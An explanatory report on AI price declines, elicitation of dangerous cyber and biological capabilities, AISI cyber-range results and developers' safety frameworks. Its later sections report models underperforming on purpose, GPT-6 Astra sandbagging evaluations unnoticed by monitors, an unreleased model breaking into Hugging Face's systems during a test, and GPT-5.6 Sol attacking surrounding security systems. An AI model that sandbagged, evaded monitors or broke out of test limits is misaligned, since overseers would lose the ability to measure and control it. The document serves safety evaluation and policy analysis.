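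*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measures the cost of answering a question instead of the price of a token. On five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a 75% score on the science test GPQA Diamond, which cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 with a model from OpenAI's o3 series. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. That is about 80-fold a year, so the example is far from typical of the 13-fold trend.

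The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches that level, by 66% a quarter. Two years later, it falls by only 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology bring the price down.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) combined the threshold method with a regression. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, then regressed the logarithm of cost on score and date, taking cost as the total for running the whole benchmark. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost at a constant score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The estimate for software engineering is the least certain because it rests on only 19 models.

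The OECD's index is closer to Zhu's in method and result. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to track quality-adjusted prices. For language models, quality is a weighted sum of several scores in the OECD's *AIKoD data*. The OECD's 2026 brief reports that quality-adjusted prices for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year.

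| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Annual fall | Price divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Each model's own price per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% | 1.07 |
| Zhu, hedonic | Price per token across all models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% (29% to 59% across treatments and benchmark sets) | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.4) |
| OECD | Quality-adjusted price per token | January 2024 to April 2026 | About 50% | 2 |
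| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark with the best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 80% to 90% | 5 to 10 |
| Roodman | Lowest cost of reaching a score | Since 2023 | 92% | 13 |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap comes from which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that were poor value for their score, the declines were smaller by almost a factor of two. But this can't explain the whole gap, because Zhu also followed the cheapest model with above-median capability by the standards of January 2025, and found that its price per token fell by only 37% a year, or 57% for the top quarter.

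The cost of reaching a score also depends on how many tokens a model uses. Roodman searches across models, reasoning settings and token budgets for the cheapest route to a score, so a model that reaches the answer with less text counts as cheaper. A price per token doesn't capture that saving. Counting tokens can also make the measured price decline slower, since many reasoning models use more tokens than older models did. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their figures are lower than Adamczewski's.

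A score on one benchmark also reflects only part of a model's general capability. Roodman and Bye report that prices fell 16-fold to 19-fold a year for mathematics but only 7-fold to 10-fold for game puzzles. Roodman uses GPQA Diamond, as do Gundlach and colleagues, and it is among the six benchmarks that Zhu flagged. If cheap recent models were trained on its questions, they can reach 75% without being as capable as the older models that did so, and the measurement will overstate how fast prices fell.

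Finally, the studies cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues leave out 2023, when prices may have dropped unusually fast, and more than a third of Zhu's period falls in 2026, when the hedonic index was flat.

The right rate for budgeting depends on how a firm chooses its models. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a month on AI. If it keeps the same models, Zhu's matched-model rate implies a monthly bill of about $93,000 after a year. If it moves to new models at typical prices for the same capability, the hedonic rate implies about $60,000. If its work resembles a benchmark and it always switches to the cheapest model and setting that can do the job, Roodman's rate implies less than $8,000, though time spent testing and switching would offset some of the saving. A firm that always wants the best model may pay more each year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running leading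 models on the same benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

A competition authority also needs to know why prices fell. Gundlach and colleagues reason that anyone can run an open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of the hardware. They therefore attribute the extra decline in closed models' prices to competition. After also removing the effect of falling hardware prices, they attribute about a 3-fold annual decline to better algorithms, the largest of the causes they consider. This breakdown is rough because sellers of open models may also accept losses or cut their margins.

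In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) infers from Roodman's figures that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, since those companies' models are also getting cheaper at every level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues' data are less reassuring for the leading companies, because in November 2025 open models offered the best value on GPQA Diamond over much of the low and middle price range, and closed models led mainly at the top.

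### The price per completed task

Zhu also tried to measure the price of finished work, by multiplying each model's price by the output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests and running the same regression. In logs, one version of this index rose by 0.31 a year from April 2025, a second rose by 0.79 from September 2025, and a third fell by 0.48 from March 2026. All three intervals include zero, and the first version's runs from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45, so the data are consistent with a large decline, a large increase, or no change.

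The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied each model's count to all earlier months. About two thirds of the observations therefore pair an old price with a later count, and the index can't show whether a model's token use changed while it was on sale.

The result doesn't contradict Roodman's 13-fold decline either, because Zhu's data on finished work include only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point the cheapest way to reach a score in Roodman's data. Benchmark questions also don't establish how the cost of longer jobs changes. The OECD warns that AI agents use far more tokens per task, so the cost of using AI may rise even as the price per token falls. Zhu recommends measuring token use every month, which would let a later study follow the cost of the same work over time.

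## Measuring the upper limit of a dangerous capability

Roodman found the cheapest way to reach a given score by searching across models, settings and token budgets. Someone who wants to misuse a model can search the same way, and needs only one setup that works. A safety test therefore has to estimate the best result such a person could get.

Testers can conclude more from a model's success than from its failure. If a model breaks into a simulated network once, it can do so under those conditions. If it fails, the task may be too hard for it, or the model may have lacked a tool, run out of tokens, had poor instructions or been unlucky. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, therefore treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework is still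 the foundation of its approach.

AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the whole point of these tests is to find an upper bound. The objection is fair because a developer can't clear a model by showing that it can do at least a certain amount of harm. No test can strictly prove an upper limit, but a model's failure is more informative when testers have ruled out explanations other than inability. Most elicitation work consists of ruling out those explanations.

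### The steps of a safety test

The tester first defines the harm and the person who might cause it. One of OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons is whether a model gives "novices", people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known threat. Testing whether a model could help experts develop a new threat would require different tasks and participants. The tester also has to consider what access the person would have to the model. A customer on a website can't freely retrain a model, but anyone can if its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. OpenAI's framework suggests fine-tuning a model as part of the test if the company plans to release its weights.

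Next, the tester chooses tasks that such a person would have to complete. A badly chosen task can fail to show whether the model has the skill in question. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives an example. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

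The tester then needs a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If each model refused tasks at that rate in a capability test and completed all the others, Astra would score 8.5% and Sol 41%, so the more capable model would look much less dangerous. Models may also recognise a test or underperform on purpose, which biases results downwards.

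Measured performance also depends on a model's tools and instructions, and much depends on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work over many steps. Using public results on programming tasks, Gringras and Salahshoor estimated that 53% of performance remains with a weaker scaffold, 69% without tools and 90% without reasoning. But the model also changed in all three comparisons, so part of each loss may come from using a weaker model. They also cite a finding by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, that elicitation made a much larger difference on some tasks than the choice of model version. The roughly threefold gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's results for o3-mini on FrontierMath is a simpler example because both tested the same model.

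The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to word the same request in several ways, since a model may fail with one wording and succeed with another. An expert who tries 20 prompts should choose the best one on practice tasks and then measure it on new tasks, because its practice score will be high partly by luck.

The token budget can affect the result almost as much as the choice of model. AISI's other simulated network in the April tests, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 15.6 with 100 million. The more capable Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens. Giving Opus ten times as many tokens therefore added 5.8 steps, and replacing it with Mythos at the larger budget added another 6.4. The person running Opus needed more money for the extra tokens, but no more skill.

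Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with a larger budget. If Opus continued to gain 5.8 steps with each tenfold increase, it would complete about 21 steps with a billion tokens. This extrapolation is rough because the later steps may be harder. A tester still learns more about the capability's upper limit by plotting results against the token budget than by reporting a single score.

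Finally, the tester needs a human baseline. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. When a test measures how much a model helps novices, the baseline is what similar people can do without the model. OpenAI's biological threshold is defined relative to the tools available in 2021. If a trial let its comparison group use today's search engines, which may include AI-written answers, the model's contribution would look smaller than it would under OpenAI's definition.

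### What different kinds of test can show

| Kind of test | What a strong result shows | What else could explain a weak result |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model has relevant knowledge | Refusals, or errors in the answer key |
| Simulated task | The model can do the work itself in that setting | Too few tokens, poor tools, or an obstacle unrelated to the skill |
| Expert red team | A skilled person can get dangerous help from the model | Too little time, or experts who don't know the model well |
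| Randomised trial | The model makes people more successful | Too few participants, or participants who aren't used to working with models |

Question sets are the cheapest tests. The Frontier Model Forum mentions LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research, and WMDP, which tests knowledge that might interest someone planning an attack. These sets are most useful for weaker models, which probably don't need a more expensive test if they consistently score below a model already judged safe. The Forum makes an exception for models with new abilities, such as operating a computer or guiding laboratory work from images, because these can add risk without raising a general score.

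Short practical tasks are more demanding. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to find a weakness in a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

Such exercises can miss large differences between models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment by the security company Irregular, reports average success rates on individual network attack tasks of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates were 100% and 85% for finding and exploiting software flaws, and 52% and 51% for avoiding detection. But on AISI's hardest simulated network, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none.

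Long tasks can magnify small differences in how reliably models complete each step. A model that succeeds at each step 94% of the time would complete 30 steps in a row only 16% of the time, while one that succeeds 99% of the time would do so 74% of the time. Real models can often notice a mistake and try again, so their success doesn't fall this steeply. Testers still need to run a model on a whole attack to find out whether it can complete one.

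An expert red team, a group of specialists who try to get dangerous help from the model, can change its approach when something doesn't work, so it may find abilities that a fixed test misses. But the result depends on who the experts are and how long they work. If one team finds a problem in the new model and another team found none in the old one, the difference may be due to the teams rather than the models.

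Only a trial with people directly measures how much the model adds to what they can already do. A randomised trial randomly assigns people to work with or without the model. The Frontier Model Forum considers such trials stronger evidence about real risk than automated tests, but the trials take longer.

They also need many participants. Suppose 150 novices attempt a harmless laboratory procedure that requires the same skills as a dangerous one. Of the 75 who use the model, 9 finish (12%), compared with 4 of the 75 who don't (5%). The model seems to have more than doubled the success rate, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about -3 to +16 percentage points. The result is consistent with the model being useless, and also with it enabling about one in six novices to succeed where they would otherwise have failed. Reporting "no significant effect" would be accurate but would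 give little reassurance that the model is safe.

The researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 10%, and few laboratories could supervise 860 beginners. Researchers can get more information from a smaller trial by also recording how far each participant gets, but then someone has to judge how much each intermediate step matters. The developer may also have released a better model by the time the trial ends.

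The result also depends on how well the participants use the model. Novices who ask vague questions and give up early may get much less from it than other novices who have months to practise. If the threshold concerns a determined novice, the researchers should train participants to use the model before the trial.

### The simulated network tests of 2026

AISI calls its simulated networks cyber ranges. Experts build them with computers, services and weaknesses, and the test begins after the attacker has gained some access. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers in four sections, according to AISI.

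In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 out of 10 attempts. An exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from 7% to 65%. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, because the test had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

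A buyer might reject a model that fails seven times out of ten, but an attacker who can try ten times, with the same 30% chance each time, has a 97% chance of at least one success. This assumes that failures have no consequences. If the first failed attempt alerted the defenders and they shut the attacker out, the chance would stay at 30%. The lack of active defenders therefore matters even more for repeated attempts than for a single one.

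AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and reports that it completed The Last Ones in 6 out of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 out of 10, while GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 out of 10. The increase from three successes to six could easily be due to chance, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more important, because no model had completed that range before. It shows that the failure in April was not a limit on what such models could soon do.

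AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range follows many recommended practices for defending a network. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but the designers of Zero Energy didn't plant one.

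On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had succeeded in every completed run without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI observed the models forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". AISI also said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models.

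GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 100% for its success rate, so chance is not a serious reason to doubt that it can usually complete this range. The count for GPT-6 Astra includes only runs that finished. If other runs stopped because the model was making no progress, its real success rate is lower than the one in the table.

The test conditions limit what the results show about attacks on a real company. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do without them. An ordinary customer should find it much harder to get the same help. No defenders watched the network or responded to the attack. A team that noticed it early might have stopped it, especially since the typical run lasted 15 hours or more. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than intended, which may have made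 the task easier. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which may differ slightly from the version OpenAI sells.

The error makes it uncertain whether the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point. It is less likely to explain the difference between the models if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access. The best-supported conclusion is that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a fairly well-protected network if it already has a foothold and nobody intervenes. In April, AISI could say this only about weakly protected networks.

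Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, meaning systems with strong protection. This is consistent with AISI's result, because the two organisations used different targets and there is no common standard for how well protected a "hardened" system must be. But a developer who took Irregular's finding as an upper limit would have been too confident about networks like Zero Energy.

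### Cost per success as a measure of risk

For an attacker who can retry freely, as for a buyer of finished work, the cost per success is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. Bowley, in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, roughly estimated that one success by Mythos Preview on The Last Ones cost $2,900 to $3,500 in April, compared with $1,750 to $2,625 for a human expert working 14 hours at British rates. Bowley concluded that the expert was cheaper and more reliable. But if the expert needs 20 hours, as AISI estimates, the same rates give $2,500 to $3,800, about the same as the model's cost.

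By December, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 on a better-protected network, roughly a twentieth of Bowley's estimate for April. The comparison is imprecise because half of the December runs cost more than the median, the setup error may have saved the model some work, and Bowley's estimate relied on incomplete data. But even if the true December cost were three times as high, it would still be far below April's.

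The cost determines how many people can afford an attack and how many attacks each of them can attempt. With $10,000 to spend on model use, an attacker could expect about three successes at Bowley's estimated cost and about 60 at $168 each. Hiring experts for the same work would cost far more than $10,000, and the attacker would have to find experts willing to break the law. An attacker who rents computing power can also run many copies of a model at once, while an expert can give full attention to only one attack at a time.

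Cost also distinguishes between models when their success rates are equal. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run, but GPT-6.2 Astra cost 61% less and took 64% less time. A faster attack leaves defenders less time to notice it and respond.

The $168 covers only the use of the model. A real attacker would also have to gain a foothold in the network, pay for computers, and avoid being caught. If safeguards stopped nine out of ten attempts that would otherwise succeed, each success would take ten attempts, and the model cost could rise to as much as $1,680. The attacker might also lose accounts. A safeguard that doesn't stop every attack can therefore still reduce the number of attacks.

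A high cost per success gives only temporary protection. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task, but only at $100,000 per success, which few criminals would pay. If the cost fell as fast as Roodman found for benchmark questions, 13-fold a year, then after one year it would be about $7,700. At the 40% annual fall in Zhu's index, it would still be $60,000. Neither rate was measured on attacks. A test report should state the token budget and the cost so that readers can judge how soon the result might be out of date.

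Open models may shorten that time further. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found open models trailing closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten. Open models are also much cheaper to run, and users can easily bypass their safeguards because no company controls access. If the four-to-seven-month gap holds, attackers could have an open model with GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities by the middle of 2027. The cost per success with safeguards off would then be a good guide to what attackers would pay for model use.

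## Judging test results against a safety threshold

GPT-6.2 Astra took over the UK's hardest test network in all twelve attempts. To decide whether OpenAI may sell the model, someone still has to judge how dangerous this capability is and how to respond to it. The large developers describe how they do this in safety frameworks, which they write themselves and can revise.

### From a score to a decision

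Judging test results begins with a capability threshold written in words. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it can automate either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The next level, Critical, applies if a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits (methods of using a flaw to break in) for them without human help. It also applies if a model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

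No test directly measures whether a model fits these descriptions, so OpenAI also sets "indicative thresholds" in advance. These are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached the real threshold. If the indicative threshold were 60% on a set of exploit tasks, a model that scored 70% could still be unable to attack a real company, and a model that scored 50% could be able to.

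The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, then reviews the scores and any doubts about the tests. It can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory trial. OpenAI describes the finding as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so the scores alone don't determine it.

A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The group recommends what to do, but the chief executive or someone they name makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse that decision. The possible outcomes are release, release with safeguards, access for selected users only, and no release.

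### Below the threshold, above it, or undecided

Suppose a developer sets its indicator at 50% on a test of 100 dangerous tasks.

| Score | 95% interval | What the score supports |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21% to 39% | The model is below the line |
| 45% | 35% to 55% | Neither conclusion |
| 65% | 56% to 74% | The model is above the line |

Whether the model that scores 45% gets stronger safeguards depends on what the testers have to prove. If they must show that a model is above the threshold, the developer will release this one without the safeguards. If they must instead show that a model is below the threshold, this one will get them. The second rule leads to fewer false clearances but more false alarms.

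Anthropic chose the second rule in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). If the company couldn't make a convincing case that a model was below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

One working attack can show that a model is dangerous, but to show that it isn't, testers usually check whether it fails at tasks easier than causing the harm. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work probably can't guide a novice through making a weapon. But a model may answer all of those questions and still be little help to a novice in the lab. So once a model passes the easy tests, the developer can no longer use them to rule out danger, but still has no proof that the model is dangerous.

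### Three developers' frameworks

OpenAI's current framework dates from April 2025. Anthropic published version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in July. Google DeepMind issued the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | High and Critical levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Descriptions such as significant help to people with basic technical training in making biological or chemical weapons | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and loss of control |
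| Treatment of uncertainty | Treats one round of testing as a lower bound on capability | Argues the overall level of risk in regular reports | Sets an alert threshold that a model should reach before the real one |
| Who decides | The chief executive, advised by a staff group; the board can reverse the decision | Company leadership; an outside trust can request external review | Google's internal governance bodies |

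Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The first version set required protections for each level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this scheme with a safety roadmap, recommendations for the industry, and Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models and its protections against them. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request external review of these reports and approve the reviewers.

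The new version makes it harder to predict what Anthropic will do after a given test result. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi regards flexibility as the new version's basic design principle and objects that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. The outside reviewers may partly make up for this, since they can challenge an argument that no one would have examined under a fixed score. But they can only judge whether the argument is sound, whereas under the old rule anyone could see whether Anthropic had paused.

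Google DeepMind's alert thresholds account for the possibility that a model may improve between two rounds of testing. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google concluded that it hadn't reached the capability level. An alert gives the company time to prepare safeguards, provided the alert threshold is far enough below the capability level.

Unlike Anthropic's original scheme, OpenAI's framework says the company may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The same test result can therefore lead to different safeguards depending on what competitors have done.

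### How outsiders graded the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. The researchers scored each company on every criterion and gave supporting quotations and suggested improvements with each score.

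Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of their shortfall with methods that others already use. In risk analysis, however, even the combined best practices would have earned only 39%, which suggests that nobody in the industry has yet worked out how to do it well.

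Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Two careful people could read the same test report and disagree about whether a model had crossed such a threshold, and the framework wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

The grades are based on written commitments rather than conduct, and they depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is. They also depend on the graders' judgement. One grader had helped write the proposal that the criteria came from, and a company with a different view of good risk management might have scored higher under its own criteria. The study predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, so the 34% doesn't apply to the current version.

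### What the law requires

Two sets of rules now refer to these frameworks. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must test their models for severe risks with up-to-date methods, state in advance what level of risk they will accept, and report to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market. In most cases they must also involve independent evaluators.

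California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments and outside evaluators' role. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. For example, a company that promised to "consider" a pause could probably keep that promise by considering one briefly, without pausing.

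Neither text specifies a score above which a company must withhold a model. The developer still sets the threshold, chooses the test and makes the first judgement, though regulators can now demand to see its reasoning.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4. Its system card, the safety report published with the model, describes a small trial in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic had estimated that the risk would stay acceptable at a ratio of up to 2.8, and that a ratio of five would add significant risk.

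The result was just inside the acceptable range, but both averages had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. If the true average without the model had been 20%, the ratio would have been more than three. Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 had passed the threshold, as it had done for every earlier model, though it had not established that Opus 4 had passed it. Anthropic released the model with stronger protections against theft and against misuse for weapons. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which raised scores by a factor of 1.7, kept the ordinary protections.

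Two months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI's biology tests cover the stages of creating a threat, from the first idea to release, and include laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI classifies a system as High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it treated the system as High and turned on the matching safeguards.

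OpenAI could be this cautious partly because it had prepared. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had set out in June 2025 how it would strengthen safeguards and expand testing as its models approached the High threshold in biology. If the safeguards had not been ready, treating the system as High would have delayed the launch, and OpenAI would have been under more pressure to find the evidence insufficient.

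Precaution soon became routine. *Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported in December that OpenAI was assuming this level of risk for its new models. This avoids wrongly rating a model below High, but outsiders can no longer learn much from a High rating about what the company measured.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

With Mythos Preview, the uncertainty was about how large a jump in capability Anthropic had found. The company had restricted access because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the UK institute's network tests that month supported the concern. The organisations given access were to use the model to secure their own software.

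In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Defenders benefit mainly from finding flaws, which they can then repair, while attackers also need exploits. The evidence was therefore stronger for the part of Anthropic's claim that favoured restricting access.

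A seven-month lead also suggests how long a restriction could help. If other developers stayed on the old trend, they would reach the same level in about November, so defenders had until then to fix the flaws the model found. Anthropic sold a model of the same class to the public earlier, in June, with safeguards, so its judgement about the safeguards did more to end the restriction than any change in its view of the capability.

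### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not "rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. It based this on a few days of internal tests and the opinions of experts. The company paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, began monitoring the model for risky actions wherever it used tools, and promised to involve government agencies in testing. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

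Another event had already shown that safeguards applied only at release could come too late. Earlier in the summer, a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. That underestimate was a kind of false clearance, made before anyone had considered releasing the model.

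OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by stopping reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. If monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

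By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. The training data might have included details of those flaws, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, that became public only between June and August. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too and used far fewer tokens. It also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack.

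Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. It built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

These are demonstrations, so they can't be attributed to weak elicitation or an unlucky draw of tasks. They still may not satisfy the wording of the threshold, which requires exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI described one browser and one operating system in detail. Extending these results to "many" systems takes judgement, though the judgement was probably right, since browsers and operating systems are among the best-protected software in common use. Irregular found that Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets, but this is more relevant to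 the second condition, about complete attacks, and a model needs to meet only one of the two.

At the time of this finding, OpenAI's framework listed no safeguards for the Critical level, only an instruction to halt further development until the company had specified some. In April 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI specified new protections in August and restarted its large training run on the 28th. But it was setting the standard while judging its own model against it, and outsiders had no earlier text to compare the result with.

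There was also some doubt about who was judging the test results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group. The company argued that the safeguards reduced the risk enough, based partly on how the model behaved in tests. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time. Astra never did, although this doesn't rule out rare failures.

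OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers instructed Astra to do badly on purpose in an evaluation, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. Astra was also less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. Astra's ability to underperform undetected makes any conclusion that it is below a threshold less reliable, but doesn't weaken the Critical rating, because a model can't fake a working exploit by underperforming. For models that can underperform in this way, OpenAI's framework calls for a better elicitation method or a cautious upper estimate of the result.

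### When the tests run out

In all four cases, tests that were once enough to clear a model no longer were. Anthropic (2026) gave this as a reason for rewriting its policy. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that the company supported had ambiguous results. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* describes the same growing uncertainty about when a model crosses a threshold.

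Critics object that when a model saturates the automated tests, the decision comes to rest on what the staff believe. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is a clear example. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether it was below the next threshold. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. The employees knew the model and the work well, but they talk to one another, so their answers were not independent, and outsiders cannot repeat the survey.

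Stelling and colleagues make a broader version of this criticism. They argue that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" give companies discretion where a framework should bind them, and that it is often unclear who can veto a release.

The developers have two replies. The first is that they resolve doubt in favour of safeguards, as they did with Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. This is a good answer when safeguards exist and are a small burden compared with a delay, but a weaker one at higher levels, where the precaution might be to stop development. The second is that judgement can take in evidence that a score leaves out. Astra supports this, since expert work on real software revealed far more about the model than its perfect mark on ExploitBench did. Expert judgement is most convincing, though, when the experts have a working exploit to show for it. When they conclude that a model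 can't do something, they have no such result for others to inspect.

### Safety cases

A safety case is meant to make such judgements open to inspection. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that the risks of using a system in a particular setting are acceptable. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. A reviewer can then see which evidence supports which step and challenge the weakest step.

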